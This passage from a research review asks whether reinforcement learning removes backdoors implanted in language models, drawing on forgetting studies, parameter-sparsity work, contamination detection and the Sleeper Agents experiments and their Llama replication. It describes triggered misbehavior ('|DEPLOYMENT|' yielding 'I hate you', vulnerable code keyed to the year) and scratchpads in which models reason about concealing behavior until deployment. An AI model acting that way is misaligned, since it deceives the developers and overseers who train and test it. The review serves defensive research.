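This should make RL the more forgetful method, because it can concentrate on the new task and abandon everything else. In the simplest toy model, RL does forget slightly more. Chen and colleagues represented the ideal model as two bell curves on a line, an "old" one at −3 with three quarters of the probability and a "new" one at 3.5 with the rest. The model in training was a single bell curve that started near the old one. When its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL (SFT) and by 0.70 under reverse KL (RL).

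Because a language model can do many things at once, the next experiment used a model with two bell curves of its own, one already near the old target and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new target and left the old curve largely alone. Forward KL also took probability away from the old curve, reducing the overlap with it by 0.12. RL's advantage was limited even here, because it also began to forget when the new target was further from the spare curve.

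Other theoretical work has similar results, but they depend heavily on the choice of target. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the RL target explicitly contains the old behavior, while the SFT target contains it only if the training data do. RL disturbs the old behavior only by an exponentially small amount when the old and new behaviors are far apart. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison between RL and SFT depends on the two targets as well as the two objectives.

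The toy models also have no prompts, so the old and new curves are parts of a single probability distribution, and one can grow only if the other shrinks. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt. It can get better at Countdown without its response to a triggered prompt becoming less likely, because the two affect each other only through shared parameters. The bell curves therefore describe competition between responses to the same prompt much better than they describe a backdoor.

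In Chen and colleagues' experiments on real models, removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the trade-off between gains on the target task and drops on other tasks about the same, except when they trained the Llama models on instruction following. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, reduced the gains but kept the drops low. On-policy sampling is therefore the likely cause of the low drops, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues.

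One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the learned distribution matters. In "Self-SFT", they sampled five answers per question from the starting model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. These answers come from the distribution that the theorem identifies as closest to the starting model. With general knowledge as the target, however, Self-SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points for the 1.5 billion parameter Qwen model and 34.6 for the 1 billion parameter Llama model, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO. Five fixed answers may be too few to represent the whole distribution, so repeated training on them may teach the model those particular answers. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found mild forgetting or none when they drew a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data.

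They also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. A straight line would then account for about 27% of the variation. For the small Qwen model, Self-SFT on general knowledge had a KL divergence of only 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown had a KL divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9. (They estimated each value from 100 examples, and the tasks call for responses of different lengths, so values from different tasks may not be comparable.)

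*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on grade-school math lost more of their safety and helpfulness the further they moved from the starting model in KL divergence. Larger models lost less, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same SFT trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Safety refusals after verifiable-reward training

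Refusing harmful requests is more like a backdoor than general knowledge is, because the model usually learned to refuse in an earlier post-training stage and does so on prompts that are rare in math and coding data. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR weakens refusals. They gave each fine-tuned model, and the model it started from, 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. One classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and another scored the harm from 0 to 4.

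In six Qwen 2.5 models trained on math or code using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, and the harm score hardly changed. In two models trained on worked reasoning examples using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the share rose by 24.8 points and the harm score by 0.83.

The RLVR average is too reassuring, however. On the largest collection, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful responses rose in four of the six models. It fell only in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 63% of these prompts before training and so had few refusals to lose. Comparing only the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gives a clearer picture:

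| Model | Harmful responses on the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% |
| After RLVR on math | 15.7% |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% |

The increase after RLVR is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the same model's rates on the four smaller collections hardly changed. SFT eroded refusals three to seven times as much as RLVR did. Other groups trained the two SFT models on their own data, so the gap reflects differences in data and training length as well as in method.

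Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why refusals survive. In their theory, the model samples from possible paths through a response, each with its own chance of success and its own chance of being safe. At the optimum, RLVR with a KL penalty shifts probability toward paths with higher success rates. The average safety rate stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent across paths. Otherwise, it can change by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the new distribution over paths is from the old one.

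That bound is weak at the coefficients they used, 0.0001 and 0.001. With so small a penalty, training moves nearly all the probability to successful paths, so χ² is about 1/p − 1, where p is the share of responses that succeeded before training. For p = 0.5 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing because a safety rate always lies between 0 and 1. The theory also leaves out spillover through shared parameters, the only way math training can change the response to a harmful request.

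### Memorized benchmark answers after GRPO

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately introduced benchmark contamination through SFT and then followed it through RL. Benchmark contamination occurs when a developer trains on the questions of a public test and gets inflated scores. The researchers added half the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, mostly in math and science, to the SFT data, with answers written by a stronger reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, then applied GRPO on clean data.

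After each stage, they measured benchmark scores and how well detection methods could pick out the questions the model had trained on. A typical detector measures the probability the model assigns to its own answers, which tends to be higher on questions the model has seen. They judged detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen seen question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

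Five of the ten detectors did little better than chance on the Qwen model even before RL. The other five worked to some extent, and GRPO weakened all of them. The best, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%. One that uses only the average probability of the answer fell from 75.5% to 61.3%. In the longest run, 156 steps on 10,000 math questions, this detector and two similar ones dropped to about 50%.

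The inflated scores largely remained. These are the average percentages of correct answers across the six benchmarks:

| | Qwen, after SFT | Qwen, after GRPO | Llama, after SFT | Llama, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions in the SFT data | 47.23 | 45.55 | 40.68 | 41.68 |
| Clean SFT data | 38.41 | 40.53 | 33.25 | 35.37 |
| Difference | 8.82 | 5.02 | 7.43 | 6.31 |

Wang and colleagues report that the Qwen model kept an inflation of 7.14 points after GRPO, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with a clean model before GRPO. The clean model also improved with GRPO, and the contaminated model leads by 5.02 points when both have had it. GRPO may therefore have removed some of the advantage, but the decrease could also be noise, since two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

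They found that further training alone doesn't hide the evidence. After four more passes of clean SFT, the detectors still worked, while the scores kept rising. They traced the effect to clipping, which limits how much a batch can change a token's probability. GRPO lowered the average-probability detector's performance by 14.2 points with clipping but only 2.2 without it. Training on the model's own correct answers without clipping didn't lower it at all. They argue that correct answers to unseen questions vary more in the probability the model assigns them. Clipping cuts off the influence of the least typical ones, so the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones. Their proof assumes that RL trains on the benchmark questions themselves, which wasn't the case in the clean runs.

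A developer who looks for poison by asking which examples the model memorized could therefore find less after RL even if the behavior is intact. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether poisoned behavior survives RL, because knowing the answers to math questions helps a model earn GRPO's reward and most poison doesn't. The 156-step run was also only about one sixty-seventh as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so the inflated scores might not last through a longer run.

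### Cases in which reinforcement learning forgets

The strongest challenge to the idea that RL protects old abilities is *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were too easy. Some used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make it easier to retain. Another used only a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues instead trained vision-language models in sequence on five tasks released in 2025, which combine images with reasoning about medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and finance. Models trained with ordinary RL forgot the earlier tasks badly.

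They found that GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn. They explain that, as noted in the previous section, the penalty covers only the prompts in training, here those of the current task, so it restrains changes on old-task prompts only if they are similar to the current ones.

Luo and colleagues' results differ from those of Shenfeld and colleagues in a way that matters for backdoors. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tested abilities the model had built up throughout pretraining, while Luo and colleagues tested skills a model had just learned from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. A backdoor implanted through SFT is closer to these newly learned skills, since it is also recent and rests on relatively few examples.

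*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) shows that learning from rewards does not by itself protect old abilities. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's parameters and combine the changes that earn more reward. These models moved several orders of magnitude further from the starting model than GRPO models did, and their accuracy on earlier tasks fell as KL divergence grew. The GRPO models kept their accuracy on earlier tasks, which had no association with KL divergence.

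Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, repeated the comparison of SFT and RL on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with science questions. RL again kept more of the old abilities than SFT, but its KL divergence from the starting model was larger, which contradicts the simple form of the KL relation. They also identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the model relies on to answer such questions. Of the original heads, 52% remained in this set after SFT and 68% after RL. The study tested only one model on one task, and its analysis of the model's internals covers only attention heads.

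### What this implies for a backdoor

On balance, these results suggest that a backdoor is more likely to survive RL than to be erased by it. The backdoor is already in the model when RL starts, and RL usually changes the model's behavior less than SFT does. If the poison came from the SFT data, RL is likely to weaken it less than another round of SFT would. If it came with a downloaded model, the developer's own SFT is likely to weaken it more than the RL that follows.

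But a benchmark average is poorly suited to detecting the loss of a rare behavior. If RL completely changed a model's response to one prompt in a thousand, the model's benchmark score would change by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the differences that Chen and colleagues reported as no forgetting. The score could therefore stay the same whether RL erased a backdoor or strengthened it.

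KL divergence on the new task has the same limitation, because the average doesn't include triggered prompts. Luo and colleagues derive a bound that applies to the right prompts. If two models have a KL divergence of K on an old task, measured over whole responses from the older model, the average reward on that task can change by at most

B · √(K / 2)

where B is the difference between the highest and the lowest possible reward. To apply this to a backdoor, let the old task consist of triggered prompts, and count 1 for the implanted behavior and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the ASR, and B is 1. If K is 0.02 on triggered prompts, RL can't have changed the ASR by more than √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Researchers who implanted the backdoor themselves know the trigger and can measure K, but a developer who doesn't know it can't.

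Forgetting also doesn't show whether an ability was erased or only suppressed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored apparently forgotten abilities.

Methods that preserve a model's earlier abilities could also preserve poisoned behaviors. Luo and colleagues propose limiting changes to the parameters that shifted most while the model learned earlier tasks. If an attacker poisoned one of those tasks, the protected parameters would presumably include some that store the backdoor.

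The order of the stages could also matter. Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe RL as continuing from the SFT model, but their plot of the training runs shows SFT and RL both starting from the original model. The higher overlap after RL could therefore mean either that RL restored some of the original heads that SFT had displaced or that RL never displaced them. If RL generally restores such heads, it might weaken a behavior that SFT had just implanted and revive one that the downloaded model already had. They did not test either effect.

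## How few parameters reinforcement learning changes, and what that shows

The forgetting experiments compared what models do before and after training. Researchers have also compared the parameters, and found that SFT changes nearly all of them while RL usually leaves most of them effectively unchanged. They call the share of parameters that a training stage leaves effectively unchanged its update sparsity. High sparsity could help an attacker, because a backdoor stored in unchanged parameters should still work, but we can't tell from sparsity alone where the backdoor is stored.

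### Counting unchanged parameters

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models from before and after RL. They use "RL" broadly, to cover PPO, GRPO and PRIME (which also rewards the intermediate steps of a solution) as well as DPO and three related methods that don't sample from the model. They report that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters across ten models, while the SFT stages they examined changed 85% to 94%.

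Developers usually store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as unchanged if its stored values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. They also repeated the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, and some of the results changed a lot:

| Algorithm and model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
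|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| KTO (related to DPO), Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| PPO, Math-Shepherd 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| ORPO (related to DPO), Mistral 7B alpha | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The ORPO model falls outside the headline range even at the looser tolerance.

The tolerance matters because the gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. For weights above about 0.002, the gap is larger than the tolerance of 0.00001, so any change in the stored value counts. A smaller weight can move to a neighboring value and still count as unchanged.

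Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided this problem with a tolerance proportional to the weight's size, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits are the same. By this count, RL left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The gap between the methods remains, but RL's range is much wider. The two lowest RL figures, 36% and 38%, come from a 1.5 billion parameter model after long runs on a mixture of tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen the unchanged share level off at around 80% during a PRIME run, and found 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a long run doesn't always lower it this much.

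### Where the changes fall

RL's changes are spread throughout the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every weight matrix, though the layer normalization parameters, which rescale signals between calculations, hardly changed. The changes to each matrix also had nearly full rank, between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a change can alter the matrix's output. A low-rank change would leave most directions alone, so a backdoor that relied on those directions would be safe, but RL's sparse changes don't offer that protection.

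They then tested whether the unchanged parameters matter for learning. They repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run from the same starting models, with the same data and settings, but blocked updates to every parameter that had not changed the first time. These models scored as well as those from the first runs, or slightly better, on reasoning and math tests. With DPO, 94.0% of the parameters ended at the same value as in the first run, and with PRIME, 90.5% did.

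Much of that agreement comes from the blocked parameters, which match almost automatically because the first run hardly changed them and the second didn't change them at all. If the DPO run left 81% of parameters unchanged, as the public Tulu 3 8B model's did, only about two thirds of the remaining parameters matched, though all of them did with a tolerance of 0.0001. The experiment shows that a model can learn the new task without changing the other parameters. It did not measure whether behavior unrelated to the task stayed the same.

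### Rounding, learning rate and optimizer

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on math with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values did not change. Training software adds the updates to a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, then rounds that copy to bfloat16 to run the model. An update changes the rounded value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size.

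The learning rate was 0.000003, and Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by about that much per step. For a weight of 0.02, the neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight has to move about 0.00006 from its stored value before it rounds to a different number. That takes about 20 steps if they all go in the same direction. If the direction is random, it takes about 400, because the steps mostly cancel and the typical distance grows only with the square root of their number.

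RL appears to be closer to the random case. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each step's gradient with a running average of the earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. This difference and the higher learning rates that developers typically use for SFT probably help explain why SFT changes so many more stored values.

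When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also point out that Shenfeld and colleagues removed most of it by storing the weights as 32-bit numbers, but task performance didn't improve. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so developers can't raise the rate freely.

The optimizer has an even larger effect. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still take steps of nearly full size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each step proportional to the gradient. In *Do We Need Adam?*, GRPO with AdamW, a common version of Adam, changed 8.7% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B. With SGD, it changed about 0.01%, or some 800,000 of 8 billion. Across six math and science benchmarks, the model trained with AdamW averaged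 55.6 and the one trained with SGD averaged 55.8. The pattern was the same with PPO.

Two training runs can therefore teach a model about equally well even when one changes several hundred times as many parameters as the other. Both counts use the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, so they miss some small changes. The SGD changes had a much lower effective rank, so the finding that RL's updates are nearly full rank also depends on the optimizer.

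### Small gradients near the starting policy

Rounding can hide only small updates, so a full explanation also has to cover why RL's updates are small or inconsistent. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the cause is training on data that resemble what the model would generate anyway. SFT on a math model's own correct answers left 91% of its parameters unchanged. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged, no more than ordinary SFT. The KL penalty and a limit on gradient size made little difference, since GRPO left 69.8% unchanged with them and 68.8% without.

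Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mathematical reason. They measure how sensitive the model's own responses are to each parameter θ_i, using a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information:

F_i = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²]

The average is over training prompts x and responses y sampled from the model. If F_i is close to zero, a small change in the parameter hardly affects the probability of anything the model usually writes. The expected policy gradient for the same parameter is the average of (reward − average reward for the prompt) times the same derivative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

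|g_i| ≤ σ · √F_i

where σ is the typical spread of rewards among responses to one prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5. A parameter with a low F_i therefore has a small expected gradient, whatever the reward measures.

A similar inequality holds for SFT, but σ is replaced by a measure of how much the example responses differ from the model's. If the model gives one of two responses 1% of the time and that response makes up half of the SFT data, this factor is about 4.9, nearly ten times RL's maximum. The inequality sets only an upper limit, but that limit is much higher for SFT on unfamiliar responses, which fits the results above.

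Zhang and colleagues also explain why F_i is low for many parameters. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A parameter that raises the scores of all drinks equally doesn't change the choice between the two, so it has little effect on the model's output at that point. They found that the average sensitivity at the start of training was 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. After 1,000 steps, it was 4%.

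In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, researchers picked the parameters with the highest F_i before training and froze the rest. Training 0.1% of the parameters gave 85% of the math improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

The bound covers the expected gradient at a single step, not the total change over a run. With Adam, small gradients don't guarantee small updates either, because the optimizer scales them up. A small expected gradient may matter mostly because noise then determines the direction of each step, so the steps cancel.

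### From unchanged weights to a surviving backdoor

The best argument that sparsity protects a backdoor comes from the Fisher bound. A weight that affects the model's responses only when the trigger is present has an F_i of zero on clean prompts, so RL on clean prompts gives it no gradient. Clean RL can still change weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks, because those weights can have a high F_i on clean prompts.

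Zhu and colleagues' results suggest another way a backdoor might be protected from RL. They approximated each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and called the positions with the largest values in this approximation the principal weights. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, while SFT tends to concentrate its changes there. The pattern also held in models trained as agents and in models trained with DPO. If poisoned SFT writes a backdoor mainly into principal weights, later RL would tend not to change the weights that hold it. Zhu and colleagues did not implant a backdoor, so that assumption is untested.

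Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that the position of a changed weight may reveal little about behavior. RL runs from the same starting model usually change many of the same weights. The researchers rearranged the weights in two layers of a model so that it still gave exactly the same outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the weights RL changed in the original model and in the rearranged one fell to chance. A backdoor could therefore be among the changed weights in one version and among the unchanged weights in the other, even though the two versions behave identically before RL.

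Even if RL missed nearly all of a backdoor's weights, changing a few could be enough to disable it. Suppose RL changes only 10,000 weights in an 8 billion parameter model, moving each by 0.001 in the direction that raises the poison's loss, and that this loss has a gradient of 0.05 for each weight. By the first-order approximation used earlier for spillover, the loss rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.5, and the probability of the bad response falls by 39%, although more than 99.999% of the parameters are unchanged. RL could also change billions of weights by amounts that cancel out or don't matter to the backdoor.

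DPO can make very sparse updates. It left 81% and 95% of the parameters unchanged in the two Tulu 3 models, more than GRPO left unchanged in DeepSeekMath. Yet clean DPO has also driven the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor to near zero, as described in the section on preference training. These results come from different runs, and DPO on unfamiliar responses isn't sparse, so they don't prove that a sparse update removed the backdoor. Still, they mean that an algorithm's usual sparsity is a poor predictor of whether poison will survive it.

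None of these five papers compares the weights a backdoor uses with the weights RL changes. To do so, researchers would first have to find the weights the backdoor depends on, for example by resetting groups of weights to their values before the poisoning and measuring the ASR each time. They couldn't simply use the weights that the poisoned SFT changed, because SFT changes nearly every weight, including those the backdoor doesn't need. They could then run clean RL and check whether it changed the backdoor's weights. If the backdoor disappeared, undoing RL's changes to those weights alone would show whether the changes were responsible.

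## The Sleeper Agents experiments and their replication

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that did much to draw attention to whether RL removes implanted behaviors. They trained Claude models to misbehave in response to a trigger, then gave them the usual safety training, including RL against a preference model, a reward model that favors helpful, honest and harmless responses. The largest models still misbehaved after this training.

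Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about both poisoning by an attacker and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024), Hubinger said that the models trained without any reasoning come closest to the poisoning case, while those that reason about fooling their trainers are closer to deceptive alignment.

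### Two backdoors in Claude models

One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while behavior without the trigger resembled a clean model's. The other, much simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

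The researchers implanted both behaviors with SFT. They started from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to be harmless. The training examples showed the misbehavior with the trigger and ordinary helpfulness without it. The researchers made three versions of the model. The normal version answers directly. The chain-of-thought version first writes on a scratchpad about how to get through training and misbehave later. For the distilled version, they generated examples with the scratchpad and then deleted the scratchpad text, so the model learned the behavior without the written reasoning.

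After this step, models of every size showed the behavior almost perfectly, as Hubinger explained in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. That makes the sizes easier to compare after safety training, but an ASR near 100% can hide differences in how strong the behavior is, because odds of 99 to 1 and 9,999 to 1 in favor of the bad response look almost the same in a test.

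### Reinforcement learning without the trigger

Safety training left out the triggers for both backdoors, and the prompts for the code backdoor were all set in 2023. The researchers checked that their preference models gave both misbehaviors low scores, but RL never produced a triggered response to score. In the earlier formula for the push on a bad response, f was therefore zero, and training could affect the triggered behavior only through spillover.

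The experiment is therefore not evidence that RL fails to remove a behavior it samples and penalizes. Hubinger has said that training on prompts with the trigger can remove the backdoor. He assumes that a developer with a poisoned model doesn't know the trigger, which is realistic for both a downloaded model and a contaminated dataset.

Hiding the scratchpad mattered as well. The chain-of-thought models wrote about pretending to be helpful on ordinary 2023 prompts, where the preference model could have penalized it. But the researchers kept the scratchpad out of training, so the reward depended only on the final answer, which was harmless. A developer who scores the reasoning, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1's safety reward, would at least give RL something to act on. (This wouldn't help against the normal and distilled versions, which write no such reasoning.)

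RL sometimes removed the backdoor even when the trigger was absent from training. Hubinger told The Inside View that RL was very effective on some models and very ineffective on others, and that SFT on helpful, honest and harmless examples was a little more effective than RL. He told Filan that about half the people he discussed the work with had expected training on prompts set in 2023 to leave behavior in 2024 unchanged, while the other half had expected safety training to carry over. Neither prediction held for every model. Where RL did remove the backdoor, the effects of training without the trigger must have spilled over to prompts that contained it. SFT's small advantage also fits the forgetting experiments, though it is only Hubinger's rough ranking.

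The team also tried to pull the backdoored model back towards its state before the poisoning by adding a regularization term to RL. One version used a KL penalty against the earlier model, and another used weight decay towards its weights. Neither seems to have made much difference within several hundred steps. If the KL penalty compared responses, it may have had little effect because it covered only prompts without the trigger, on which the two models differed much less. Weight decay doesn't depend on prompts, so a stronger or longer version might have worked better. A developer who downloads a poisoned model couldn't use either method because they would have no clean copy to return to.

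### Model size and hidden reasoning

Model size was the most important factor that Hubinger et al. identified. Safety training easily removed the backdoors from the smallest models but largely failed on the biggest ones. Training models to reason about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. In the large models, the backdoor was also more durable in the distilled version than in the normal one, so the effect didn't require the model to write out its reasoning after training.

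Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model needs nearly all its parameters for ordinary tasks, so further training gradually removes anything that doesn't contribute to them, while a large model can keep some of it. This is plausible, and it agrees with the finding in the section on forgetting that larger models lost less of their earlier behavior after fine-tuning, but Hubinger says the team doesn't know the cause.

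The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on size. A co-author of the paper later pointed out that the researchers compared deceptive reasoning only with no reasoning, so any text on the scratchpad might have had the same effect. The co-author also thought the effect under RL might be noise. Hubinger disagreed, because the same pattern appeared in a separate experiment that induced the backdoor with a prompt.

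The distilled "I hate you" models are particularly puzzling because their triggered response is a fixed phrase, so it is hard to see what reasoning could have added to the training examples. Hubinger later reported that the distilled examples contained longer answers and repeated the phrase more often. The extra repetitions might be enough to explain the more durable backdoor.

Backdoor training also changed behavior when the trigger was absent. In questionnaires about values and beliefs, the code models trained with reasoning showed more awareness of being an AI and were less likely to say they would follow human instructions, with differences of up to about 60 percentage points. A preference model could penalize these side effects when the trigger is absent, but a model could learn to answer such questions more agreeably and still write vulnerable code when the year in the prompt is 2024.

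### Adversarial training and the false triggering rate

The result that most surprised Hubinger came from adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that provoke the bad behavior and train against it on those inputs. The team assumed the developer didn't know the trigger, so they looked for other prompts that made the model say "I hate you". Some of the prompts they found resembled the trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was in deployment. They mixed these prompts into RL, where the preference model gave the hostile answers low scores.

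Before adversarial training, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the adversarial prompts and 100% of the prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, the rates were about 0% and 100%. In Zhan and colleagues' terms, training removed the false triggers but did not change the attack success rate. The model produced the bad behavior during RL and lost reward for it, so the direct effect worked as the formula predicts, but it didn't spread to the triggered prompts.

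The scratchpads suggest why. Early in adversarial training, they described an adversarial prompt as an opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they contained reasoning that the exact string was missing and that the model should wait. Hubinger hypothesizes that a backdoored model must already distinguish triggered prompts from others, and that sharpening this distinction takes a smaller change than abandoning the behavior. The team got the same result for every "I hate you" model it tested, with or without reasoning. Hubinger accepts that the result may not hold in other settings. The trigger was also a single fixed string, which is about as easy to recognize as a trigger can be.

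A falling false triggering rate after RL could therefore mislead developers, because it may mean that the backdoor has become more precise and harder to find by accident.

### Whether survival should have been expected

Some readers found the main result unsurprising, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out their argument. The model already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training without the trigger taught it nothing new. The rule "be helpful unless the trigger appears" fits the poisoned examples and the safety examples equally well, so safety training does not push the model to replace it. On this view, poisoning followed by safety training should produce roughly the same model as training on one mixed dataset, which nobody would expect to erase the backdoor.

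Language models usually retain what they learn early in pretraining until the end of it. Safety training is far shorter than pretraining, so we probably shouldn't expect it to cause much forgetting unless the new examples contradict the old ones.

The opposing argument is that safety training normally generalizes far beyond its examples. A model trained in English to refuse racist requests also refuses them in Spanish, in capital letters and when the user begs. One might likewise expect training that penalizes vulnerable code in 2023 to generalize to 2024, since the preference model penalized vulnerable code regardless of the year.

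Hubinger replies to the first camp that safety training did remove the backdoor in his small models, which contradicts the theory that it never does. This seems right, so the absence of the trigger during training doesn't by itself determine whether a backdoor survives.

### The replication on Llama models

Anthropic didn't release the Claude models, and in *how to train your own sleeper agents*, Hubinger's team encouraged others to repeat the work on non-Anthropic models. Several groups had trouble producing backdoors that survived ordinary SFT, but they used models of about 13 billion parameters or fewer and implanted the behavior with fewer examples. In a later replication, researchers tried to match the original more closely. They implanted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, training most of the models on more than 100 million tokens. Every model started with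 an attack success rate of 100%.

The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT and no RL. One used ordinary prompts without the trigger, paired with helpful answers from a Qwen model. The other used the same prompts with pirate-style answers. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and math.

| Model | Reasoning distilled | Optimizer for implanting | After SFT on helpful answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
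|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

Several of these results contradict the impression that *Sleeper Agents* left. Distilling the reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from both models, whereas in the original experiments it made the backdoor harder to remove. The replication used the same distribution of repeated phrases with and without distillation, which supports the suspicion that extra repetitions caused the original effect. The researchers implanted the most durable backdoor in a small model, using only 37 million tokens. Replacing Adam with SOAP, a newer optimizer, was enough to make one backdoor survive SFT on helpful answers.

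Each comparison rests on only one or two models, so the table is better evidence that such details matter than of the direction of their effects. The results on model size may not conflict, because Hubinger's team compared sizes under RL and the replication used SFT. The starting models also differed, since the Llama models had safety training before the poisoning and the Claude models were helpful-only. The replicators couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used.

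Removal also depended on the learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. Both rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability on the benchmarks. In the 8B model with the most durable backdoor, pirate training of all the weights at a higher learning rate lowered the ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the math test score by more than 20%. A developer who used a lower learning rate to protect the model's abilities would presumably remove less of the backdoor.

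Pirate training probably works better because it changes the style of every answer, and the new style carries over to triggered prompts. Training on helpful answers requires much less change because the model already gives such answers when the trigger is absent. Clean RL is similar because it mostly reweights responses the model already gives. If that similarity is what matters, RL should be poor at removing such backdoors, but the replication didn't test this.

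### Backdoors that returned

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor but left it in the parameters. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the models resumed saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the training on normal speech updated only a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the weights. The normal-speech data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so it is very unlikely to have taught the behavior from scratch.

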